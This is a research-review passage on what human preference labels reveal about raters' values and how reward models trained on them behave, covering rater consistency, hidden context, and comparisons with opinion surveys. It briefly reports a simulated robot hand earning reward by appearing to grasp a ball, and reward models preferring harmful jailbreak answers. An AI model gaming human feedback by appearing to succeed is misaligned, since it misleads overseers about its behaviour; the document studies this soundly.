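Movva and colleagues also tested whether a preference they had found in the labels affects a reward model. They took the pairs from Chatbot Arena in which the refusal feature was strongest. Typically, one response refused a request for sexual, violent or otherwise harmful content, and the voter chose the other, which complied. The researchers swapped the labels on up to 1,000 of these pairs and trained reward models on the modified data.

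The reward model trained on the original labels chose correctly on 8.9% of the safety questions in RewardBench 2, where guessing would give 25%. Swapping 1,000 labels raised this to 46.2% and hardly changed the model's performance on other subjects. This is unusually direct evidence that the labels affect the reward model's choices, since the researchers changed nothing else.

The experiment also shows that a small share of the comparisons in a dataset can account for a conspicuous feature of a reward model. The 1,000 pairs were a small part of a dataset drawn from two releases of roughly 100,000 and 140,000 comparisons. On Chatbot Arena, the people who ask for an explicit story are also the ones who vote on it, so these labels may reflect a minority with unusual requests. An auditor who saw only the low safety score might conclude that Chatbot Arena's visitors in general like harmful content.

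### How much do raters differ?

All the effects so far are averages over raters. Community Alignment identifies the rater behind each label, and many raters judged enough pairs for Movva and colleagues to estimate individual preferences. They gave each rater $a$ her own coefficient for each feature $j$ and assumed that these coefficients follow a bell curve:

$$\beta_{j,a} \sim \mathcal{N}(\beta_j, \tau_j^2)$$

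For each feature, $\beta_j$ is the average preference and $\tau_j$ is the spread, which measures how much raters disagree. The most divisive feature by far was prose instead of lists, with an average of −0.37 and a spread of 0.42. The researchers estimate that 18% of raters prefer prose, although it has the largest average penalty in the dataset. Raters differed least about features such as food and outdoor activities, with spreads of 0.07.

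Sustainability was among the five most divisive features, with an average of −0.28 and a spread of 0.22. If the bell curve fits well, about 10% of raters favour answers that mention it. The effect also varied with raters' politics ($p = 3.3 \times 10^{-7}$) and, less clearly, with their country. A difference between groups could be better evidence of a value than the average, because raters in every group should mark down irrelevant answers. But raters wrote many of their own prompts, so one group may have asked more questions to which sustainability was relevant.

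Knowing a rater's individual preference improved predictions only slightly. When the researchers used 16 of a rater's conversations to adjust the coefficient for prose, the accuracy measure for that rater's other choices rose by at most 1.1%.

### Value categories and written principles

Two other methods describe preference datasets in ordinary language. The first classifies what the responses are about. In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) drew up seven categories of human values from the philosophical literature, including "Wisdom/Knowledge", "Duty/Accountability" and "Justice/Human & Animal Rights". Five researchers assigned 6,501 examples from HH-RLHF to these categories. They agreed closely on a trial set of 200, scoring 0.85 where 1 is perfect agreement. The team then trained a classifier to label three whole datasets, and it was right in 84% of the 500 cases they checked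 by hand.

Knowledge and information seeking were the most common values in HH-RLHF, and justice and rights the least common. But the shares are almost identical for the responses that raters chose and those they rejected:

| Category | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Wisdom/Knowledge | 33.84% | 33.71% |
| Information Seeking | 31.71% | 31.82% |
| Justice/Human & Animal Rights | 1.76% | 1.76% |

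The low share for justice therefore doesn't show whether raters cared about it. The categories mostly follow the subject of the conversation, which both responses share. For example, the researchers filed a question about which branch of the military has the most personnel under wisdom and knowledge. The classifier was also limited to 128 tokens, so in a long conversation it may have processed only the opening, which is the same in the chosen and rejected versions.

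The other two datasets can't reveal preferences in this analysis either. For WebGPT Comparisons, an OpenAI dataset, Obi and colleagues classified the first answer in each pair, whether or not the rater had chosen it. The third dataset, Alpaca GPT-4, has only one GPT-4 answer per prompt, so it contains no choices. Value Imprint can show which subjects a dataset covers, and so where its labels could be informative, but it can't show what the raters value.

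The second method, *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024), does use the labels. It searches for a short list of written principles, called a constitution, that lets a language model reproduce the raters' choices. A language model first reads individual labeled pairs and proposes principles that might explain the labels, such as "select the more polite output". The method groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. It then has a language model apply each remaining principle to every pair, and keeps those that agree with the labels more often than they disagree. Finally, a language model judges pairs using only the finished list, and the researchers count how often it picks the same response as the raters.

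The method can recover rules that the researchers know in advance. On 30 artificial pairs that favoured cats over dogs, green over blue and lemon over raspberry ice cream, it often produced principles close to the real ones. In a harder test, the researchers reversed all the human labels in the AlpacaEval dataset. GPT-4o's choices matched 34% of the reversed labels without a constitution, but 61% of the labels in half of the data when it used a constitution derived from the other half.

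On the original labels, GPT-4o did about as well without a constitution as with one, because its default choices already matched most of the raters' preferences. High agreement on ordinary data is therefore weak evidence that the listed principles explain the raters' choices. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that different constitutions can fit the same labels equally well, and that none of them shows how the raters reasoned. Their software displays this warning with every constitution it generates.

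Movva and colleagues compared their method with Inverse Constitutional AI by taking the ten strongest features from theirs and the ten strongest principles from the other on each of five datasets. After they adjusted for length and the other items on the same list, 43 of their 50 features predicted raters' choices, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. Inverse Constitutional AI tended to produce general principles and missed both the votes against refusals on Chatbot Arena and the penalty for sustainability. But finding more predictors doesn't bring a method closer to the raters' reasons, and the sustainability feature, though a good predictor, is the one most likely to mislead readers about those reasons.

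Findeis and colleagues also used their method to explain why two groups of PRISM raters differed from the average. People born in one region ranked the model Mistral 7B unusually high, and people born in another ranked Llama 2 7B unusually low. For the first group, they selected 30 pairs in which a rater had chosen Mistral's answer over another model's. The resulting constitutions included a preference for conciseness, which suggested that this group likes short answers. For the second group, they selected 80 pairs in which a rater had rejected Llama's answer, and the constitutions often included a preference for more detailed answers.

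This way of selecting pairs undermines the explanation. Since Mistral wrote every winning answer in the first set, any principle that distinguishes Mistral's style from other models' styles will fit the labels. If Mistral's answers were shorter, for example, the method would have found a preference for conciseness in any group. To learn what the group valued, the researchers would also have needed the pairs in which its members rejected Mistral's answers.

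## When does a rater's choice express a value?

In a position paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Ghafouri and colleagues question the usual assumption in preference-data analysis that raters prefer the answers they choose. They draw on survey research going back to 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that people who answered the same political questions months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. Many apparently had no opinion and answered only because someone had asked. Such an answer is called a non-attitude.

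Ghafouri and colleagues sort raters' responses into four kinds. The examples come from PRISM, and in each one the same person scored the same text more than once.

| Kind of response | What produces it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference but has to answer | A polite reply to "Hello" gets 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms a judgment on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model gets 87 and 54 |
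| Measurement artefact | The rater misreads the text or the task | A reply that only repeats the user's words gets 47 and 1 |
| Genuine preference | The rater has a real taste or value, though it may not be settled | A reply that agrees with a political statement gets 63 and 85 |

A preference that a rater forms only when asked can still reveal something about her values. A rater who finds the same neutral answer balanced one day and evasive the next may care about both balance and candour, but each score reflects only what she noticed that day. The way a question is asked can also change which option a rater appears to prefer. In experiments from the 1970s, people chose one option over another and then assigned a higher numerical value to the one they had rejected.

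### Four checks on a choice

A genuine preference should survive changes that have nothing to do with it. Let $r_a(x,c)$ be rater $a$'s response to item $x$ under condition $c$, which covers things like the date, the wording and the order of the answers. If she judges a set of items $X$ twice, her temporal consistency is the share of items on which she responds the same way both times:

$$\text{Temp}_a = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \mathbf{1}\big[r_a(x,c_1) = r_a(x,c_2)\big]$$

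The framing check uses the same formula but changes the wording instead of the date, and the order check swaps the positions of the two answers. The cross-item check tests whether her responses to different items about the same value are consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues take low temporal consistency as a sign of non-attitudes and sensitivity to wording as a sign of constructed preferences. If her choice depends on the order, she may be putting little effort into the task.

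*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a test in which ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers and judged the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons, with a margin of error of at least 11 points. They were so inconsistent about answers they had first called "slightly better" that the researchers tested their models only on choices rated "much better".

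Leaving ties aside, there are at least two explanations for people repeating 68% of their choices. They may have had firm preferences about 36% of the pairs and chosen at random on the other 64%. They would then repeat all of the firm choices and half of the rest, which makes 68%. Or they may have had a mild preference about every pair and picked the option they preferred 80% of the time, since $0.8^2 + 0.2^2$ is also 0.68. The share of labels that give some evidence about values would be 36% in the first case and 100% in the second.

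Asking raters a third time wouldn't separate the two explanations, because both predict three matching choices for 52% of the pairs. Their predictions first differ at the fourth rating, and only slightly (44% against 41%). Ghafouri and colleagues accept that developers can reasonably train on weak preferences, but argue that the usual statistical models can't distinguish them from non-attitudes. They tell the two apart by an item's content, which requires judging what people could plausibly care about.

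### The same text, different scores

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), raters scored replies by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Each position stood for a number from 1 to 100, which raters couldn't see. They had no guidelines about what makes an answer good. In the first turn of a conversation they scored up to four models' replies together, and in later turns they scored two replies from the model they had liked best. PRISM was not designed to test consistency, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that a slider adds some noise to each person's scores.

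Ghafouri and colleagues counted a pair of similar items as inconsistent if the same person had scored them at least 15 points apart. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent. In the dataset described in *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), for which 100 Americans each rated the harmfulness of 150 requests to an AI system from 0 to 100, 240 of 673 pairs (35.7%) were.

Both rates probably overstate the problem. Of the 136 pairs in PRISM, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical responses. In the other 71, the rater may have liked one response more than the other. The rate also depends heavily on which pairs count as similar. An appendix to the paper uses the same similarity threshold but counts 43,933 pairs, and 55% of them are inconsistent.

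When the prompt, response and model must all be the same, 44 cases remain, with gaps of 15 to 90 points. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of them as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. Since they selected these cases for their inconsistency, the proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are among all ratings. The classification is also partly circular. They classified all 18 cases of generic small talk as non-attitudes, but one of their criteria was whether they could imagine anyone having a preference about the exchange.

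PRISM's design may also explain some of these gaps. Raters saw each reply next to others, so the same greeting could look worse beside a livelier one than beside a broken one. In later turns, both replies came from the same model and could be identical. In one of the 44 cases, a rater gave scores of 100 and 50 to the same reply to a thank-you message that mentions tips on investing. The same exchange is unlikely to have happened twice, so the rater may have seen two identical replies and marked one down just to make a choice. If so, the gap came from the interface and is not evidence of whether the rater's opinion lasted.

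PluriHarms has no repeated items, so the researchers could test only the effect of wording. The 673 observations come from just seven pairs of requests, and the researchers considered one request more harmful than the other in four of those pairs. For the three pairs they considered equivalent, a rater's two scores were within 15 points of each other 70.8% of the time and more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. In the most extreme case, a rater gave two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems scores of 100 and 0.

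A single researcher decided which requests were equivalent, and not everyone would agree. For example, of two requests about reverse-engineering an app that were judged equivalent, one asks for detailed steps, while the other specifies that nobody will exploit the weaknesses found. A rater could reasonably consider the first more harmful.

People can be very consistent when the question is clearer. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar two AI responses were on a five-point scale. When they saw a pair again much later, in reverse order, no score changed by more than one point. This shows that repeating pairs in reverse order is a practical check on raters, but it doesn't show that preferences are stable, because similarity is not a matter of taste.

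People's general wishes may also be steadier than their individual choices. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 PRISM raters back after two years for the experiment reported in *PRISM-X*. When participants reread their earlier descriptions of how an AI should behave, 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences, though this is a generous measure of stability because it is easy to agree with one's own words. Participants also talked to four models at once, scored each conversation and ranked the models. Their scores and rankings put the same model first only 68.8% of the time. That is far above the 25% expected by chance, but low for two judgments by the same person about the same conversations.

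### Are inconsistent raters more lenient?

Ghafouri and colleagues report that in PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the other half, and the correlation between inconsistency and average score was −0.65. If inconsistent raters differed from the others only by random error, their average scores would be about the same. The paper also states that removing the inconsistent raters changes the majority's verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6% of requests.

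This would matter a great deal for anyone inferring values from such ratings, because the pool's apparent tolerance of risky requests would come partly from people without stable views. However, the measure of inconsistency here is not a repeated rating. The researchers grouped the requests by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and computed

$$\text{inconsistency}_{a,t} = \frac{\text{variance of rater } a\text{'s scores within theme } t}{\text{variance expected for a random set of } a\text{'s scores}}$$

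They interpret a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent preferences. But Li and colleagues wrote requests at 11 levels of harm, from benign to clearly dangerous, and a theme can include several levels, so a careful rater should give requests within it different scores.

Suppose a theme contains five requests of increasing severity. One rater considers the whole subject off limits and scores them 90, 95, 90, 95 and 90. Another judges each request separately and scores them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. The variances are 7.5 and 1,000. If a random set of either rater's scores has a variance of 1,000, the ratios of theme variance to random-set variance are about 0.01 and 1. The second rater is more lenient, with an average of 50 against 92. By this ratio, the second rater also appears to have no real preferences, even though both raters might repeat their own scores exactly a week later.

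Other results fit this explanation. Average human scores in PluriHarms correlated at 0.59 with the intended level of harm, so raters responded to severity. Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, politics, education and other traits hardly predicted inconsistency. It varied more between themes than between people, which could happen if some themes contain a wider range of requests.

The 18.6% figure is also uncertain. In the paper's appendix, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters and took the majority verdict. Using only the more consistent raters flipped 17 of the 150 verdicts, or 11%, and using only the less consistent ones flipped 11. The two counts add up to 28, or 18.7% of the verdicts, which is close to the headline figure.

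### Does the noise average out?

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that carelessness alone doesn't explain raters' inconsistency, because it persists among people who pass attention checks and varies with wording and content. They estimate that repeating 5% of the items would add only $250 to a $5,000 project. They concede that nobody yet knows how widespread the problem is or whether removing inconsistent raters improves a reward model.

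Errors partly cancel out in a large dataset when they come from raters who choose at random. Random choices shrink the gap that a reward model learns between two answers but don't reverse it. If half of all labels come from people who have no opinion and choose at random, an answer that everyone else picks 80% of the time still wins 65% of the time.

Unlike random choices, habits don't cancel out. Suppose half the raters have no opinion and pick the longer answer 70% of the time, while the other half choose without regard to length. The longer answer then wins 60% of the time, so the reward model learns a preference for length that nobody would defend.

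### Instructions and interfaces

Labels can also be consistent because everyone followed the same instructions. Coyne points out that whose judgment raters give depends on how the question is worded. Raters asked "Which best fits company policy?" are supposed to apply the designers' view, while raters asked "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" are supposed to report what they think the public believes. A rater who answers either question honestly may reveal nothing about her own values. Quality control can have the same effect if a company keeps only the raters whose answers match those of its own staff.

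Small changes in wording can affect labels. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites an experiment in which paraphrasing the guidelines lowered agreement between raters from 0.81 to 0.72, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The raters had confirmed that both versions described the same task.

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested whether they could change people's choices without changing what those people wanted. Participants learned the rules of a driving game in which each move loses a point, a coin earns one point and reaching the destination earns 50. They then compared pairs of short routes. A person can judge a route by the points collected along the way, called partial return, or by how far it falls short of the best possible play, called regret.

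The two standards can conflict. In an invented example, the car starts five moves from its destination. Route A drives away for three moves and picks up a coin, while route B drives towards the destination for three moves. A earns −2 points and B earns −3, so A has the better partial return. But A leaves the car eight moves away, so the best possible total is 40 after A and 45 after B, which gives A a regret of 5 and B a regret of 0. Two people who both want the highest score could therefore choose differently if one judges by partial return and the other by regret.

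The researchers randomly assigned participants to groups and tried three interventions:

| Intervention | People per group | Effect on choices |
|---|---|---|
| Showing each route's partial return or regret | 39 to 43 | Clear shift towards the standard shown (p < 0.01 for both) |
| Teaching people to calculate one of them | 10 | Clear shift towards the standard taught (p < 0.01 for both) |
| Changing only the question | 9 | Small shift towards partial return (p < 0.05), no clear shift towards regret |

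In the last experiment, the neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved choices towards partial return, but asking which reflected "better decision-making" made little difference. The effects were also hard to predict. In a version of the game with random teleportation, a question designed to promote a third standard moved choices significantly towards regret instead. When people moved to a different game after training, those trained in partial return still applied it, while those trained in regret showed no shift.

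Because the researchers had taught everyone the same scoring rules, they could attribute the shifts to how people turned a goal into a choice. Someone who saw only the labels might have concluded that one group valued coins and another valued reaching the destination. However, the groups were small, and the result doesn't transfer directly to chatbots. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the difference between these standards largely disappears when people judge single responses instead of sequences of actions. In earlier experiments they cite, which are more relevant to chatbots, people who knew that their answers would train an AI system sometimes overrode their own judgments to teach it the norms they wanted it to follow.

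### What did the rater think the AI did?

A rater can also have clear values and apply them to something that didn't happen. In an early experiment with a simulated robot hand, people watched videos and rewarded the hand for grasping a ball. Sometimes the hand was only between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes interpreting such feedback as a judgment of what the person believed had happened.

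In their model, a person judges behaviour by its features. Let $R_\omega$ be how much she values feature $\omega$, $\lambda_\omega$ how strongly the behaviour really has it, and $\epsilon_\omega$ how strongly she believes the behaviour has it. Then

$$\text{value by her own standards} = \sum_\omega \lambda_\omega R_\omega, \qquad \text{feedback she gives} = \sum_\omega \epsilon_\omega R_\omega$$

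In the misleading videos, the hand did not grasp the ball, but people believed it did. For the feature "grasps the ball", $\lambda$ was therefore 0 and $\epsilon$ was 1. Given this belief, their positive feedback shows that they valued grasping. A researcher who ignored their beliefs would conclude that they liked to see a hand in front of a ball.

Knowing a rater's beliefs may still not be enough to infer her values. Suppose she always assumes that confident answers are accurate and hesitant ones are not. If she scores the confident answers 1 and the hesitant ones 0, her feedback fits equally well with valuing only accuracy, only confidence, or both equally. Lang and Forré prove that this ambiguity disappears if the rater's beliefs about the examples she sees vary enough to separate the features. Here, her score for one answer that she recognised as confident but wrong would be enough.

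Their work is theoretical and assumes that the researcher knows how the rater divides behaviour into features and what she believes about each one. Preference datasets rarely record either. Yet mistaken beliefs could explain some of the less flattering preferences in reward models, such as the high scores for details about events that never happened. Raters who took these details for facts may have chosen them because they valued accuracy.

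### One label, four explanations

Suppose a rater sees the same advice in standard English on the left and in Southern dialect on the right, and chooses the standard version. Her choice could have at least four causes.

| Cause | What happened | Check | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | She likes advice less when it is in dialect | All the checks below | She keeps choosing standard English |
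| Instruction | The guidelines asked for a professional tone | Remove that line for a random half of the raters | The preference disappears in that half |
| Belief | She assumed that the dialect version was less accurate | Tell a random half of the raters that an expert has confirmed both versions | The preference disappears in that half |
| Inattention | She clicked on the left without reading | Show her the pair again later with the sides swapped | She chooses the left again, which is now the dialect version |

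Swapping the sides on which two responses appear can reveal one rater's habit of favoring a side, if she sees enough pairs. The checks for instructions and beliefs work better with separate groups of raters, because a rater who remembers the original guidelines or her first answer may stick to them. If a belief caused her choice, she still treated the dialect version worse, but she resembles an employer who guesses at a group's average productivity without disliking its members.

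### Why consistency is not enough

Consistency checks cannot detect some misunderstandings. Suppose the designers use "helpful" to mean informative, but a rater takes it to mean emotionally supportive. When a user has lost his job, she prefers an answer that comforts him to one that lists the benefits he can claim. She would make the same choice next week, with the answers in the opposite order, or if asked which answer better "assists the user", and she would choose similarly in other conversations. The checks compare her responses only with each other, so they cannot reveal a misinterpretation that she applies every time.

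Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge this limit. The rater does have a stable preference, but it is about a different question from the one the designers had in mind. A researcher might conclude that the rater wants AI systems to put comfort before information, when she may only have thought the task was to judge comfort.

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest finding such cases by interviewing 10 to 20 raters about how they understand the criteria. Designers can also ask for separate ratings of accuracy, completeness and clarity instead of one rating of quality. A statistical method called differential item functioning detects items to which groups of otherwise similar raters respond differently, which can mean that they interpret the question differently. But it only detects differences between groups, so if all the raters took "helpful" to mean supportive, it would find nothing, and the designers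 would have to ask them what they meant.

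## Whose values can a reward model trained on many raters show?

Even if every rater understood the question and had stable preferences, a reward model trained on all their labels would give each response only one score. Suppose 70% of the raters choose response A over response B 80% of the time, and the other 30% choose A 20% of the time. A then wins 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 62%, of the comparisons, and the reward model learns a gap of 0.49 between the two scores. It would learn the same gap if every rater chose A 62% of the time.

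| Rater pool | A wins | Two different raters agree | One rater repeats her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% choose A four times in five, 30% one time in five | 62% | 53% | 68% |
| Everyone chooses A 62% of the time | 62% | 53% | 53% |
| 24% always choose A, the rest choose at random | 62% | 53% | 62% |

The first pool contains two opposed camps, the second has no camps, and the third has a committed minority among people with no preference. Developers can't distinguish these pools by measuring agreement between different raters, however many they recruit. The pools differ only in how often a rater repeats her own choice, which developers can't learn from the reward model's score. They can measure it if the dataset identifies the raters and includes each rater's repeated choices on the same pair.

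### Votes instead of averages

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity, the instructions she followed, or a momentary lapse of attention.

They prove that hidden context turns Bradley–Terry training into a kind of election. With unlimited data, and with every pair of responses compared equally often, the reward model ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule. The Borda count of response $a$ is its average chance of beating the responses in the set $\mathcal{A}$:

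$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} P(a \text{ preferred to } b)$$

Suppose 60% of raters prefer A to B and B to C, while 40% prefer B to C and C to A. A wins 60% of its comparisons against B and 60% against C. B wins only 40% against A but all of them against C, so it wins 70% overall. The reward model therefore scores B above A, although most raters prefer A. If the developers had not shown raters C, A would have scored above B.

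The scores also don't reflect how much each outcome matters to people. In an example by Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from students, most of whom come from high-income families. These students would rather not see information about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college, so training lowers the score of answers that mention them. If 80% of students lose one unit of value from the mention and 20% gain ten (invented numbers), the answer with the information wins only 20% of comparisons, even though the average student gains 1.2 units from it.

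A reward model's ranking of responses matches the raters' average values if differences between raters affect the value of every response in the same way. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee the correct ranking by average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. A high score from a model trained on a mixed pool of raters therefore doesn't show that they value the response highly on average.

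### Can a model recover the disagreement?

As a partial remedy, the same researchers train reward models that give each response a distribution of values instead of one number. In one version, the model outputs a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$, and predicts choices with

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution used earlier for callbacks.

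The researchers tested this on HH-RLHF, where raters had judged about half of the pairs for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness. The models had no information about which aim applied to which pair. The researchers measured how much of the variation in value came from the responses themselves rather than from hidden context. The responses accounted for 89% of the variation with only the helpfulness labels, 77% with only the harmlessness labels, and 53% with both. The drop to 53% shows that the method detected the conflicting standards in the mixed labels.

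An ordinary reward model showed no such warning. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful behaviour. The model trained on helpfulness labels preferred the harmful answer 52% of the time, compared with 4% for the model trained on harmlessness labels. The model trained on both preferred it 25% of the time, a figure that describes neither set of judgments.

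The distributional model identifies responses with conflicting labels, but not which raters are on each side. It also can't distinguish between conflicts caused by different values, different instructions (the cause here), and carelessness. And because it treats the scores of responses A and B as independent, it can't represent a group of raters who like A and dislike B.

Labels from several raters on the same item give more direct evidence of disagreement. The five-country dataset in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* includes more than 2,500 sets of responses, each judged by at least ten people. Researchers can use such data to check whether a reward model correctly predicts how often raters choose each response.

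In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) tried a small version of this check on 150 pairs of answers. They asked three people how many out of ten others would prefer each answer, and compared the average estimate with a reward model's prediction. The correlation was 0.80 for questions with one correct answer but 0.57 for questions with several. Three people's guesses are a weak substitute for a poll, but the model seems to predict a population's preferences less accurately on questions where people can reasonably differ.

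### Comparing scores with opinion surveys

If a reward model did predict a pool's choices well, its scores should give the share of the pool that would pick each answer to a survey question. Elle used this idea in the comparison of seven reward models with American opinion surveys, which covered 60 demographic groups and 493 questions. For a question $q$ with a set of possible answers $C$, the share for answer $\omega$ is

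$$P(\omega \mid q) = \frac{e^{r(q,\omega)}}{\sum_{c \in C} e^{r(q,c)}}$$

The arbitrary constant cancels because all the answers belong to the same question. Elle then calculated how far the model's shares would have to move along the scale of answers to match a group's. The resulting alignment score is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for the greatest possible distance.

This score depends on which answers a model gives higher rewards and on how far apart those rewards are. Suppose a group's answers to a four-option question split 40/30/20/10.

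| Invented reward model | Scores for the four answers | Shares (%) | Alignment with the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong preferences | 2, 1, 0, −1 | 64, 24, 9, 3 | 0.84 |
| The same preferences, halved | 1, 0.5, 0, −0.5 | 46, 28, 17, 10 | 0.97 |
| No preference | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 0.83 |

The first two models rank the answers identically, and noisier raters alone could have produced the smaller gaps. A model with no preference matches the group about as well as the first model.

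In Elle's results, alignment depended mostly on the choice of reward model. Alignment with PRISM's raters as a whole ranged from 0.73 for one model to 0.93 for another. The ranking of groups by how well each model matched them was more consistent across models, but much more so for income groups (a rank correlation of 0.91) and political parties (0.83) than for education (0.42) or ethnicity (0.30). The finding that the models best matched less educated people is therefore based on a category in which the rankings differed considerably between models.

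Even a consistent ranking of groups can reflect tiny differences. Elle's measure extends one that *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar et al., 2023) applied to language models. In that paper, OpenAI's davinci had an alignment of 0.800 with both moderates and Black respondents, 0.797 with white respondents and 0.777 with very liberal ones. The figure for moderates was lower, at 0.687, for OpenAI's later model text-davinci-003.

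Elle also tested whether the reward models gave higher scores to stereotypes. In one test, a Christian and a Muslim flee from an explosion, and the model scores three answers to the question of who probably planted the bomb, including that nobody can tell. In another, it scores three sentences that might follow a description of an Arab man: a claim that he is probably a terrorist, a claim that he is a pacifist, and an irrelevant remark about a dog.

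In the first test, Beaver and DeBERTa tended to favour stereotyped answers, while two models built on Pythia tended to favour "unknown". In the second test, Beaver and DeBERTa chose all three kinds of sentence about equally often, including the irrelevant ones, while UltraRM and LLM-Blender favoured stereotypes. Beaver and DeBERTa may have scored irrelevant sentences so highly because they handle such text badly, so their stereotyped answers in the first test are weak evidence that they or their raters are prejudiced.

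### Resemblance is not membership

A reward model's scores can match Southerners' opinions even if none of its raters were Southern. Starling, one of Elle's seven models, learned from AI feedback, so its resemblance to a group isn't evidence of where any raters lived. The models trained on people's labels could have acquired the same opinions from their base models, since people who rate chatbot answers seldom judge answers to survey questions.

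Even if the opinions did come from the raters, they might not show which group the raters belong to, because different groups can hold the same opinions. If 55% of Southerners support a policy, 55% of a particular pool of New Yorkers might too. Surveys describe the average member of each group, and the people who sign up to rate chatbots may not be typical of their own groups.

Elle tested whether reward models predict a group's choices better when the prompt describes someone in that group. The description was a short biography, an instruction to answer as a member of the group, or a survey question with the group's answer. The effects were very small (0.06 to 0.15 on a standardised scale), and most models matched the groups better without the description. One likely reason is that ordinary preference data don't describe the rater in the prompt, so the models had little chance to learn how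 a person's background affects her choices.

Even when a demographic prompt brings a model's ratings closer to a group's, the model may not be representing the group. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) reports that giving language models a demographic profile shifted all their ratings in one direction, which didn't reliably depend on the group. The models had rated politeness at 0.38 on average, compared with 0.58 for people, so raising the ratings brought them closer to the group's. For offensiveness, larger increases made the match worse (correlation −0.93).

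Changing how a question is asked can also shift the answers by more than the cultural differences researchers want to measure. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, put survey questions to five leading chatbots. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for the text of an answer instead of its number. These changes often moved the answers by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human data, which is 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

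Khan and colleagues also re-examined a claim that GPT-4o values lives in some countries above those in others. When they offered four options with no neutral answer, the model's answers ranked the countries. When they added the option "No preference", it chose that every time. The apparent strength of the preference therefore depended on the options, though GPT-4o may still have a leaning, since a forced choice can expose a slight one. Elle's method can record indifference only as equal scores, and Elle left refusals out of the possible answers.

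A reward model scores answers instead of writing them, so Khan and colleagues' results don't transfer directly. Elle tested different formats on only one of the 493 questions and found no significant change in how the models ranked the answers.

### Training on one group at a time

A known-groups test is more direct. Researchers take groups of raters already known to differ, train a model on each group's labels, and check whether the models differ in the expected way. They often use the PRISM dataset because it records raters' backgrounds in detail. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) notes that public preference datasets rarely offer such detail.

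In one small experiment, researchers tested whether labels on neutral conversations could transmit a country's opinions. They trained four chatbots on the choices of PRISM raters from the US, the UK, Chile and Mexico, using about 600 preference pairs per country. They left out conversations about values or controversies. They then compared the chatbots' answers to international survey questions with the real answers of people in each country.

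The chatbots did not reliably match opinion in their own raters' countries. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the US and UK models matched their own countries about 0.02 better than the others, while the Chilean and Mexican models matched theirs 0.03 and 0.02 worse. All four confidence intervals included zero. Every model, including the two trained on Latin American raters, was closest to American and British opinion. The US and UK models differed slightly in style, for example in their use of colons, but a classifier could tell their texts apart only 53% of the time.

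This null result is weak evidence about what a larger test might find. The chatbots had only half a billion parameters and were trained directly on the labels, without a reward model. Raters also have few chances to express a political preference in neutral conversations. Even on PRISM's other topics, the paired answers rarely differ in values, which is why training on them barely recovered a known preference for traditional values.

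In *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two existing reward models separately for each of seven countries, using PRISM raters' choices. They then tested how well each fine-tuned model predicted the choices of other raters from the same country. The table gives the accuracy in percent for three of the countries and the average for all seven.

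| Raters | OpenAssistant, before | After | Tülu 3, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 51.6 | 60.9 | 51.6 | 52.2 |
| Chile | 54.5 | 60.0 | 63.6 | 63.6 |
| South Africa | 64.1 | 61.8 | 63.4 | 61.5 |
| Average of seven | 58.6 | 62.1 | 62.6 | 62.9 |

Training on compatriots' choices improved the older OpenAssistant model by 3.6 points on average but barely changed Tülu 3. If the gains came from national values, both models should have benefited. OpenAssistant may instead have learned patterns in PRISM that hold in every country, such as which language models raters generally liked. Separating these explanations would require testing each country's model on raters from other countries, which the main results don't include.

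The test groups were also small. The researchers included countries with more than 20 raters and held out about 15% of raters for testing, so a country near the minimum would have had only three or four test raters. Results from so few people may reflect individual tastes more than national ones.

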